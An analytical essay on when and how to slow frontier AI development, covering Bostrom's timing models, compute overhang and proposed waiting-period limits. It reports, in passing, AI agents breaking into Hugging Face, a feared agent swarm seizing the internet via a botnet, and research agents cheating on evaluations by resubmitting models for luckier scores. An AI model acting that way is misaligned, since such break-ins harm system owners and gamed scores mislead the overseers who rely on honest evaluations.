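For a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's model gives a best delay of 8.1 months, compared with eleven years in the worked example. Nearly all of the difference comes from the annual death rate before launch, which is 2.5% in his model and 0.7% in the example. He gets 2.5% by assuming that people have a constant chance of dying and an average of 40 years left. But most people die old, so the true rate starts at around 0.75% and rises as today's population ages. Even if it averaged 1%, the best delay in the worked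 example would be eight years. Bostrom's model therefore overstates how many people would die during a short delay, initially by a factor of about three, and many of his short delays are probably too short even on his own ethical assumptions.

### How ethical assumptions change the answer

The next three models change how much the extra years of life count. The table below shows the best wait for five combinations of risk and safety progress. Its values come from the tables in the online forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Each model keeps the assumptions of the one to its left and adds another. The last column shows the risk that remains at the best launch time in the final model.

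| Risk today, and share removed each year | Years of life only | Plus 3% discounting | Plus life twice as good | Plus diminishing value | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 10% | 8.1 months | 2.6 years | none | 1.1 years | 17.9% |
| 20%, 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 2.3 years | 4.1% |
| 50%, 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years | 20.6% |
| 50%, 1% | none | 29.1 years | none | 4.4 years | 47.9% |
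| 80%, 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years | 58.1% |

**Discounting** gives less weight to distant years of life, which reduces the benefit of a successful launch. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice an ordinary one, instead of 35 times, so it makes sense to take less risk with the life people already have. The effect is greatest when safety progress is slow.

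**Better quality of life** after the launch also increases what people gain from launching, which shortens the wait. This effect has a limit, because even if life afterwards were 10,000 times better, people would have to survive the launch to enjoy it. Waiting would therefore still be worthwhile if it cut a high risk quickly. A large enough improvement in quality also reverses the effect of discounting, because an impatient person wants the better life to start sooner. With a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 3% lengthens the wait by about a year if quality stays the same, but shortens it by a year if quality doubles.

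**Diminishing value** means that ten more years matter more to someone who would otherwise live for 30 years than to someone who would otherwise live for 1,390. Bostrom models this with a standard measure of risk aversion, which he sets at 0.26 based on research in health economics. At this fairly mild level, a person would refuse a coin toss between immediate death and twice as much life, but would accept one offering slightly more than two and a half times as much. Many people would refuse that too, and for them the waits in the table are too short. At the highest risk aversion Bostrom tests, the wait in the first row rises from 1.1 to 1.9 years.

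Some ethical theories also give extra weight to people who are worse off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and may not live to see a later one. Although poor countries have younger populations, he notes that people there still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

If a life is "full" at about 70 and further years add little, young people have the most to lose from a failed launch, and the best date is much later. Bostrom rejects that premise because he thinks people place less value on extra years mainly when they expect to spend them in poor health. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

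### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

All of these models assume that safety improves at a constant rate and that superintelligence is ready to launch today. Bostrom's more elaborate version drops both assumptions. Before the system exists, researchers can only study weaker ones, so he assumes that safety progress is moderate. Once it exists but before its full release, they can test the real thing and use it to help with their work. He divides the time after that point into four stages:

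- For 0.3 years, research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year.
- For the next year, the rate is 25%.
- For the next five years, it is 5% or 10%, depending on the scenario.
- After that, it is 2% indefinitely.

The first two stages together cut the risk by almost half. If the system is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until it arrives, the best pause after that is 3.6 months for a risk today of 5%, 9.4 months for 20%, and 1.3 years for 50%. If the decision-maker can also speed up development, the best plan for a 20% or 50% risk is to eliminate the five-year wait and then pause for 1.3 years, an approach Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

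The exact lengths of these pauses mean little, because 3.6 months and 1.3 years appear throughout his results as the points at which he assumed progress would slow down. He gives reasons to expect a burst of safety progress once the system exists, but no measurement of its size or duration. If the burst were small, there would be much less reason to hurry towards it. Whether late months are more valuable is a central dispute about when a slowdown should start. The plan also requires the developer to stop once the system works, when the temptation to release it is greatest.

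The result is also sensitive to changes in the death rate. If medicine made people live much longer without superintelligence, fewer would die during a pause, so the best pause would be longer. In the same scenario with a starting risk of 80%, the best pause is 2.2 years. It rises to 22 years if the death rate before launch falls to the level Bostrom expects afterwards and the discount rate is 1.5%. If weaker AI made the world more dangerous, for example by helping people make biological weapons, the best pause would be shorter. Bostrom thinks a change for the worse is more likely around that time, because new treatments must pass clinical trials before they can save many lives.

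In the last version the decision-maker doesn't know the risk and learns about it from tests. The chance that a system fails a test equals its true risk, so a system with a 20% risk passes four times out of five. Even such weak tests are useful. In the scenario above they lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cut the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another scenario they shorten the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, with slightly more risk at launch, because systems that keep passing can launch sooner. As with Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limits, the best policy depends on the evidence, so it can't be a date fixed in advance. Bostrom adds that the tests are only worth having if decision-makers will act on the results.

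### Badly run pauses

Bostrom's calculations assume that one person can set the launch date. He warns that real attempts to delay AI could do more harm than good, and that his models don't support any particular policy on their own. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause later. A pause could also drive research into secret projects or to less careful countries, and a national security exemption would shift it to the military. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI might advance very suddenly afterward. Strict enforcement could leave behind a powerful system of control, and a temporary ban might become permanent.

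How serious these dangers are depends on who pauses. Bostrom is least worried about a leading developer using part of its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends on its own when a rival catches up. In early 2026 he estimated such leads at only a few months. A government moratorium or an international ban could last longer, but would be harder to end at the right time. He is more open to the United States and China agreeing to a short suspension of large training runs, perhaps with inspectors to check that the biggest data centres are idle.

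One reader objected that many of these warnings describe a failed pause. A successful pause, the reader argued, would also stop work on chips and algorithms, and would end once there was broad agreement that continuing was safe. That is a fair description of a good pause, but governments can only decide to attempt one, and they have to account for the chance that it fails. Bostrom lists the ways a pause might fail without estimating how likely any of them is, so his list isn't enough to judge whether an attempt would be worthwhile.

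Another reader suspected that the model could lead to endless delay. If the model's best delay is three years, running it again a year later for the people alive then might give three years again. That would happen only if safety had made no progress, because the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile stays the same from year to year, and each year of research brings the actual risk closer to it. Endless delay could more plausibly come from the people in charge. Bostrom points out that if they are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may have its own reasons to postpone the launch for decades.

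### Counting future generations

A few years of delay seem a much smaller loss to someone who cares about everyone who might ever live. Deaths during the delay still matter, but extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. Bostrom argued from this impersonal view in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

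Suppose humanity faces a 0.1% chance of extinction each year from causes that superintelligence would remove. With the worked example's 20% starting risk and 10% progress, the best wait under Binder's rule is 29 years, when the launch risk would be 0.9%. If the other dangers amount to only 0.01% a year, the best wait is 51 years. At 0.1% a year, a ten-year delay would add about a 1% chance of extinction from those dangers but lower the launch risk by 13 percentage points.

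The same rule shows how safety research can backfire. A government that believes it has a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war would launch an AI system once the risk fell to about 9%, even though humanity would do better to wait until the risk was below 1%. A safety technique that cut the risk from 15% to 8% could therefore lead such a government to launch a system it would otherwise have held back.

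Most people probably care about future generations to some extent, without giving them the overwhelming weight that this calculation does. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader reran Bostrom's model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to make humanity's future safer. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait went from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 to 1,008 years, and the risk at launch from 18.6% to 6.3%. If people would give up half of their life expectancy, the wait was at least 28 years in every case the reader tried. (The same reader found a mistake in the original table, where the wait for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year should be 31.4 years instead of 14.3.)

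In Bostrom's simplest timing model, whether we launch within a year or wait a decade matters only moderately to people alive today, so even a limited concern for those who come later can decide which is better. This is a serious problem for anyone using his numbers as a guide.

### Growth against extinction

Economists have studied a related choice. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2024) considers how long a society should run AI that speeds up growth but brings the same risk of human extinction every year. Bostrom reports that the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

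A small calculation of this type shows how sensitive it can be. Suppose that AI raises consumption by 10% a year, carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, and can be switched off safely at any time, with people keeping what they have gained. A society that runs it for $T$ years survives with probability $e^{-0.01T}$ and ends up with $e^{0.1T}$ times its initial consumption. It should stop when

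$$\frac{u(c)}{c\,u'(c)} = \frac{0.10}{0.01} = 10$$

where $u(c)$ is the welfare from a year of life with consumption $c$. The left side is what a year of life is worth, measured in years of consumption. Suppose this value is 6 today. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for another increase.

If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, the value of a year of life after $T$ years is $6 + 0.1T$. It reaches 10, the level at which the society should stop, after 40 years, when the total chance of extinction is 33%. If extra consumption loses its value faster (a risk aversion of 2 instead of 1), the value is $7e^{0.1T} - 1$, which reaches 10 after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4.4%. These inputs are illustrative, but both values of risk aversion are common in economics, and switching from one to the other changes the acceptable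 risk by a factor of more than seven.

Jones also finds that people should tolerate far more risk if AI lowers death rates. This helps explain why Bostrom accepts such high risks. More money adds little to a rich person's well-being, but another 50 years of healthy life may add a great deal. The economic case for taking large risks therefore depends more on whether AI would greatly extend lives than on how much it would raise incomes.

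Growth can also change how much a society spends on safety. In earlier work, Jones (2016) argued that richer people care relatively more about staying alive, which can make it best to slow growth or direct research towards safety. Aschenbrenner (2020) used the same idea to argue that faster growth could help if humanity can already build dangerous technologies but isn't yet rich enough to protect itself well. Growing faster could shorten this dangerous period and improve humanity's chances in the long run, even if the risk is higher at first.

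### Objections and replies

The most common objection to Bostrom's paper is that it leaves out future people. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this especially troubling because Bostrom's earlier work helped persuade others to care about the distant future. Haggstrom worries that politicians will use the results to justify racing ahead, while Bostrom can say that he was only working out what one ethical view implies. Haggstrom also points out that Bostrom sometimes favours an immediate launch at a 95% risk. Bostrom does so only where the model assumes no safety progress and no discounting, in which case waiting achieves nothing.

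Bostrom replied to similar criticism in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole of ethics, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible position and so deserves a separate analysis. He added that governments spend much more on people alive today than on future generations. One critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction as long as everyone alive today is happy. The critic is right, because government spending is evidence for giving future people less weight, but not for giving them none.

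Even people alive today may want things that the models don't count. Jan Kulveit, another commenter, mentioned wanting one's children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom suggests that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because old people would wait for their grandchildren's sake while young people would hurry for their grandparents' sake. He agreed that accounting for a wish for humanity to continue would require the impersonal analysis he had set aside.

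Another objection concerns a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also stand for the share of people who die. In his models, a 97% chance that everyone dies therefore counts the same as the certain death of 97% of people, with very long lives for the rest. The commenter who pointed this out thought that almost everyone would find the second deal horrifying. The first is arguably worse, since it would probably leave nobody to rebuild. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people may be wrong in a way that allowing a risky technology isn't, and that the second deal would be far more unequal. Both replies rely on moral considerations that his models leave out.

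Inequality is a problem for the main calculation too, because it assumes that everyone would get the longer life. In one commenter's example, only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires get it, and average life expectancy rises by about four hours. The example is extreme, but the argument that an early launch helps the poor and the sick depends on their receiving the treatments. Bostrom says that questions about who benefits are beyond the scope of his paper.

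Other readers asked why he didn't estimate the chance of extending lives without superintelligence, given how much it would change the result. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but said it has been slow so far. He added that if people were safe, both individually and as a civilization, even the person-affecting view would favour much slower and more cautious development.

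Haggstrom's other main complaint is that the paper never mentions consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. Kulveit made a similar point about the comparison with surgery, in which the patient's wishes seem to play no part. Bostrom answered that a patient who makes the final decision still benefits from an analysis of the risks, and so would whoever decides about AI. That is a reason to do the calculation, but it leaves open whose answer should count when people disagree. On his own account, people would disagree even if they agreed on the risk, because a healthy 25-year-old can wait much longer than someone who is dying.

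## Should a slowdown start now or closer to the danger?

In March 2023, more than 1,000 AI researchers and other experts signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training any model stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. The labs continued training after the letter, which Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes as an early case of insiders urging caution.

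In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that year couldn't act coherently on their own and weren't capable of much deception or cheating. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models, by contrast, a "gold mine", and thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

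He changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

### What researchers have learned from recent models

The best evidence that recent models help safety research comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In this study, agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train smaller models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour and tried again. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also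 improved results on a test the agents had never seen.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving them up to eight hours each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150, and no 2023 model could have done this work.

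The study gives less support to the comparison with bacteria, because research on weak models was evidently of some use. In the main experiments, the agents repaired small models with at most about seven billion parameters, some of them from 2024, and the repairs also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In separate runs, agents repaired much larger models directly, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. For flattery, 98% of the agents' methods built on a technique that researchers had published in 2023, the year of the letter. The agents closed 29% of the gap to a perfect score on flattery when they had the survey of earlier research, and 21% when Chen and colleagues withheld it (one run each).

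So Amodei is right about some failures and probably wrong about others. Researchers could already study flattery in 2023, but nobody could have watched a swarm of agents attack the system grading them. The study also covers only failures that existing tests can measure. Chen and colleagues warn that the hardest failures may appear only when an agent works for days, which would make alignment improve more slowly than capabilities. They caught their own agents cheating in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try for a luckier score.

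### What else the time could have bought

Extra time is useful for more than alignment research. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares slow political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Legislators can start drafting laws, and engineers can start protecting a company's secrets, before models become dangerous. Giving outside evaluators employee-like access didn't have to wait for better models either. Amodei committed Anthropic to it only in September 2026, although he says banks offer a precedent.

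Six months would have been short for any of this, and nothing in a pause on training forces anyone to pass laws or improve security. Nor does it follow that the pause had to come early. If dangerous models would arrive in month 36 and a six-month pause postpones them to month 42, legislators have 42 months to prepare whether the pause comes in month 1 or month 30. Work that needs only calendar time gains equally from both, while work that needs advanced models gains more from the later one. (Security is a partial exception, because thieves can't steal a method that nobody has discovered yet.)

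Amodei's question about what to do with the extra time therefore tends to favour a later slowdown. The main argument for starting early must then be that a later slowdown might not happen in time.

### Reasons to wait

One reason to wait is that a company or country whose rivals keep going can stop only until they catch up, so it can use its lead only once. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, puts the American lead over China at several months, which is less than the extra year or two that Amodei wants. Westover also thinks the lead is larger than it looks, because much Chinese progress builds on American progress. If so, an American slowdown would slow China too, and each month of it would use up less than a month of the lead. This reason to wait mostly disappears if every major developer joins the pause.

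Work by Chen and colleagues suggests that AI may also make each month of safety research more productive. But the same models speed up capabilities research, so waiting for better automated researchers helps only if the eventual slowdown restricts their use in capabilities research and not in safety research.

Another risk is a false alarm, one of Bostrom's worries about badly timed pauses. A commenter in the forum discussion *AI pause can be the best course of action* imagined a failed campaign to stop GPT-5, after which "literally nothing majorly bad happens", and then the same with GPT-6 and GPT-7. By the time a dangerous model arrived, people would ridicule the idea of a pause. GPT-5 and GPT-6 have since come out without a catastrophe, but the heads of several leading labs now support slowing down, so the failure of the 2023 letter evidently didn't discredit the idea permanently. A pause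 that had actually happened, cost a lot of money and seemed pointless might have discredited it more.

### Why a late slowdown might fail

Westover, writing for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, criticizes a plan under which companies must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before they deploy it, and must halt development if they fail. He compares waiting to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. The brakes may work more slowly than expected, even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is. He thinks the auditors couldn't locate the edge anyway, because nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a model capable of serious harm is safe.

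In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) agrees that the uncertainty won't clear up in time. Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that superhuman AI kills everyone at about 50%, a rough figure that he says reflects unresolved debates. He expects people's actions over the next two to ten years to decide the outcome. Within that range, a slowdown planned for year eight would come too late if the danger came in year three.

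In a simple model of this uncertainty, the danger is equally likely to arrive at any time between 6 and 30 months from now, with no warning, and a slowdown that starts after it arrives is worthless. If $q$ is the chance of starting too late and a late month of slowdown is worth $v$ times as much as an early one, waiting is better than starting now when $v(1-q) > 1$.

| Decision to slow down | Chance of being too late if it takes 6 months to take effect | A late month must be worth more than | Chance of being too late if it takes effect at once | A late month must be worth more than |
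|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0% | – | 0% | – |
| In 6 months | 25% | 1.3 early months | 0% | 1 early month |
| In 12 months | 50% | 2 early months | 25% | 1.3 early months |
| In 18 months | 75% | 4 early months | 50% | 2 early months |

Bostrom's several-phase model would pass even the strictest of these tests, but it assumes that the developer can't miss the right moment. Reliable warnings would also strengthen the case for waiting. The difference between the two halves of the table is the value of preparing the ability to slow down before deciding to use it, which Carlsmith (2026) calls "building the brakes" in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks the case for this preparation is quite strong. Being able to slow down faster lowers the risk of waiting, so people who want to slow down late have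 at least as much reason to prepare as people who want to start now.

When to start depends partly on how long a slowdown would take to work. In the comments on *AI pause: the case for ASAP*, a forum post from mid-2026, one reader thought the US government could get about 80% of the way to a pause just by ordering the big American labs to stop, and cited the controls on Anthropic's model Fable as a sign that the government can act quickly. Another replied that stopping public releases while development continues may be worse than useless.

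An international agreement would take longer. One commenter listed the steps: winning over policymakers and the public, working out how to track chips, negotiating, negotiating again after the first round fails, and then agreeing to start two years later. Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, reports that the first official reactions to the proposal in Amodei's essay were negative. Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". The two governments have since moved towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which would be a much smaller step than agreeing on a shared limit.

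Westover adds that a company shows rivals it is serious by giving something up now, since they have little reason to believe a promise to stop later. For this reason, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race.

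An early pause might also make a later one easier by building the machinery and showing that a pause can be done. COVID-19 suggests that this isn't guaranteed. One reader of *AI pause: the case for ASAP* pointed out that scientists learned a great deal from the pandemic, but opponents of the restrictions also had time to organize. Another reader was evenly split on whether an early pause would make a later one more or less likely, and nobody in the discussion had good evidence either way.

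Lifland also disagrees with Amodei about how long a slowdown would need to last. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, rather than one or two. If he is right, there is little choice between starting early and starting late. For example, if reducing the risk that far takes eight more years and the danger is two years away, people who want that level of safety can't wait for the months when a slowdown would help most.

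In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" but wants to slow down for "this most treacherous stretch of the journey". He forecasts that a catastrophic swarm could be 6 to 12 months away, in which case a measure that takes six months to work has to begin almost immediately.

### Compute overhang

The most common technical objection to a pause is that progress would catch up as soon as it ended. The argument goes like this:

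1. How capable a new model is depends largely on how much compute its developer uses and how efficient its algorithms are.
2. A pause stops large training runs, but factories keep making chips and researchers keep improving algorithms.
3. The gap between the best model that exists and the best model developers could train grows. This gap is the compute overhang.
4. When the pause ends, developers use everything they have accumulated at once, and capabilities jump.

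The jump could be more dangerous than steady progress because developers would skip the intermediate models. Researchers would have no chance to study them, and society would have no time to adapt.

The size of the jump depends on what continues during the pause. If developers normally quadruple the compute used in their largest training runs each year, and better algorithms triple the effectiveness of each unit of compute, effective compute grows 12-fold a year. The table uses these illustrative rates to show what happens when a two-year pause ends and developers immediately use whatever has built up.

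| What continues during the pause | Jump in effective compute | Normal progress recovered at once | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and algorithms, at full speed | 144-fold | 2 years | none |
| Chips only | 16-fold | 1.1 years | 0.9 years |
| Algorithms only | 9-fold | 0.9 years | 1.1 years |
| Both, at half their usual growth rate | 12-fold | 1 year | 1 year |
| Neither | none | none | 2 years |

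The first row shows the full overhang argument, which depends on strong assumptions. Companies must keep buying chips that they can't yet use for training, and researchers must keep improving algorithms without large experiments to test them on. Developers must be able to manage a training run with 16 times as much compute and two years' worth of new algorithms without learning from intermediate runs first. The limit must also disappear all at once.

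Even in that row, a pause delays a danger that would have arrived during it until the pause ends, but it doesn't delay one that would have arrived later. Overhang is therefore a stronger argument against pausing long before the danger than against pausing close to it. With a full overhang, the six months without training proposed in the 2023 letter would have made no difference to the models of late 2026. Those models would have arrived six months later if there were no overhang, leaving more time to prepare for them.

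One reply is to end the pause gradually, raising a ceiling on training runs step by step so that developers still build and study the intermediate models. But someone would have to keep enforcing the ceiling while large stocks of chips were available. Carlsmith points out that cheating becomes more rewarding over time, because as algorithms improve, any compute that escapes the rules can produce a more capable model. He also expects algorithmic research to be much harder to monitor than access to chips.

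Another reply is to stop making the chips that can train frontier models. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed replacing them with "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but lack operations needed to train new ones efficiently. Two of the researchers, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the proposal to Nautilus. The plan would halt frontier training for perhaps ten years and prevent most of the hardware from piling up. But algorithmic improvements could still accumulate, as in the third row of the table, and over ten years they could be large.

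### Could development restart?

An opposite worry is that AI development would never recover from a pause. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that only two forces drive AI forward: the steady improvement of chips known as Moore's law, and growing investment. Investors pay for data centres because they expect better models, so a pause would remove their reason to pay. Restarting would be difficult once they had left, so wolajacy concludes that a pause "probably equals an AI winter", a long period with little funding or progress.

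If chip performance doubled every two years and spending stayed flat, the fourfold increase that takes one year in the example above would take about four years. That would be a severe slowdown but not a halt. This estimate does not account for better algorithms, which are not among wolajacy's two forces.

wolajacy's evidence that markets are easily frightened is a recent crisis over Nvidia's Jensen Huang. According to *AI #196*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, the market fell so far that Trump intervened to reinstate him. The episode shows that prices can drop quickly, but not that money stays away for years after the cause is gone.

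A smaller episode suggests the opposite. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had postponed training. The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* says the company's shares rose about 7% that morning, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day and the delay was only about six weeks. The rise therefore doesn't show how investors would react to a two-year delay.

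A pause would lead to a collapse only if investors valued future models far more than current products. Albergotti's *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (2026) suggests that a costly race for the most capable models may not be the best sales pitch. A company that kept selling existing models during a pause would still have revenue and customers, and it could keep its staff. Irving's *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) describes a pause in which researchers move to alignment and product work instead of losing their jobs, and training resumes if other companies don't follow. Keeping those researchers would make restarting much easier, at least after a short pause.

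The fear of a collapse also conflicts with the fear of an overhang. A large hardware overhang would build up only if companies kept buying chips throughout the pause, and a collapse would happen only if they stopped. A short pause might cause the overhang and a long one the collapse, and algorithms could improve in either case, but the same pause can't cause both a large hardware overhang and a full collapse. Critics who raise both objections should say how long a pause they have in mind.

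People also disagree about whether a failure to restart would be bad. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Someone who thinks humanity needs decades to make it safe might welcome a slowdown that investors enforced without a treaty.

### Evidence that could change the answer

Researchers could test how well safety methods developed on models from 2024 or 2025 work on each new frontier model. If the methods kept working, there would be less reason to save the slowdown for later. If they failed with every large increase in capability, months of slowdown close to the danger would be much more useful than earlier ones. The study by Chen and colleagues favours starting early, but a model 4.7 times as large is a small step compared with the growth expected before the danger.

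The case for waiting would be stronger if automated researchers could handle alignment failures that have no ready-made test. If they mainly sped up capabilities, there would be less time left to react. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic. It also describes Garicano and Imas's reply that each further step of progress is getting more expensive. If rising costs soon cancelled out the acceleration, there would be less need to hurry.

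The time between a serious incident and a binding response would show how quickly governments can slow AI development. Months after the break-in at Hugging Face, Nautilus reported that the American and Chinese governments had so far refused to slow AI through regulation. Waiting would be much safer if a government could stop internal development within weeks of an incident. It would be safer still if independent evaluators who examined the same new models usually agreed about which ones were dangerous, and later incidents proved them right.

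## How much would each proposed limit slow AI development?

A government that could act within weeks would still have to choose whether to limit the compute a company uses for research, the AI models that help with that research, the capability of what the company builds, or the danger it may create. Some of these limits would delay AI by years and others by days.

### What each limit restricts

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sets out the AI Futures Project's options for the US government. It proposes starting with a simple pause, moving to limits on compute or on the models used for research, and eventually capping the risk itself. The table adds variants that others have proposed.

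| Limit | Example | What an inspector must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | All compute serves customers | That no compute trains or improves models |
| Minimum compute shares | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | How the company uses its compute, and whether it publishes the safety work |
| Cap on research compute | None, or a tenth of what companies spend on compute at the end of 2026 | How much compute goes to research |
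| Waiting period | 14 days, 60 to 90 days, six months or nine months | Which models work on AI research |
| Risk ceiling | 1% existential risk per company per month | The danger itself, as outside assessors estimate it |
| Safety case | No deployment until auditors accept the company's argument | The model, its safeguards and the argument |
| Capability limit | No model above an agreed score until safeguards improve | Test results that are comparable between companies |

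Lifland and colleagues would begin with limits on compute because an inspector can count chips and check which model a researcher used, but can only estimate danger. They think the government could order a pause today with almost no preparation, by requiring companies to use all their compute to run existing models for customers.

Minimum shares for safety research are harder to enforce, because capability research can look like safety research. To deter mislabeling, Lifland and colleagues propose requiring companies to publish the code and results of their safety work. A company that labeled capability research as safety work would then be funding research its competitors could use. But researchers would avoid using the company's secret methods in published work, which could make that work less relevant to frontier models. Lifland and colleagues would therefore start at about 5% and raise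 the share to perhaps 25% once the rules worked.

With a waiting period, auditors have to look at what a model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research. Exemptions for safety research and testing would be useful, but companies could abuse them. Westover also suggests a fixed-date version, which would ban doing AI research with any model made after January 2026. That ban would become stricter every month, whereas under a six-month waiting period the permitted models would keep improving.

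Some of these limits could also take effect only after a trigger. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes defining in advance which kinds of automated AI research are too risky. A company that did such research would have an incentive to move its compute and staff to services for customers or safety work.

### Amodei's speed limit

In his second essay, Amodei argues that the risk of people losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well researchers can see what it is doing, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. He believes the right choices can make the risks of AI very small, so he wants to slow development enough to make those choices without giving up AI's benefits or letting authoritarian states build it first.

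He proposes a law with five elements:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using it internally.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test the models.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors with no human intervention or understanding.
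5. The government would pace the frontier by blocking models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

The speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could make the period much longer. Amodei wants a waiting period because recursive self-improvement has no obvious starting point. AI companies have used models for years to write data-filtering code and make their chips run more efficiently, so a ban on every use of AI in AI research would also forbid routine work.

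Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It has also postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model until at least January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay.

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate what these measures would achieve.

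| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 day waiting period | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day waiting period | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

In the model, the six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

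All these figures are medians of very wide distributions. For the 60 to 90 day period, Lifland also assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company that improved its models in many small steps might rarely have to wait.

A waiting period slows research because people have to work with an older model. If AI progress doubled the speed of research every four months, a 14-day wait would initially reduce research to 92% of its unrestricted speed, and a 75-day wait to 65%. If the speed doubled every month, the same waits would reduce it to 73% and 18%. The rule therefore slows research most when progress is fastest. Lifland and colleagues hope that this will make the rule acceptable to people who don't expect rapid self-improvement, since on their forecast it would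 slow research only slightly.

### "14 days!"

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day commitment absurdly small. He supposes that Anthropic will lose control of its models after six more generations. Even if all progress stopped for 14 days per generation, the loss of control would come only 84 days later. The real delay would probably be shorter, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. Lifland's figure of four weeks supports Häggström's complaint.

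The longer waiting period would add less than half a year, which also falls short of the extra year or two that Amodei wants. An agency could lengthen the period, but his proposal doesn't specify when it should.

Amodei calls the 14-day waiting period a "first small step", and Lifland agrees that practising the technique is worthwhile. The experiment could show whether a company can keep a new model out of its own research and how much this slows its staff. The results would help anyone designing a longer waiting period, but the experiment itself would make the next few models only slightly safer.

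Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes the more basic criticism that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that good practice and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. The rest of Amodei's essay depends on this claim. A delay of several months could be valuable if alignment needs only a little more work, but the proposed waiting period would hardly change the outcome if alignment needs ten more years.

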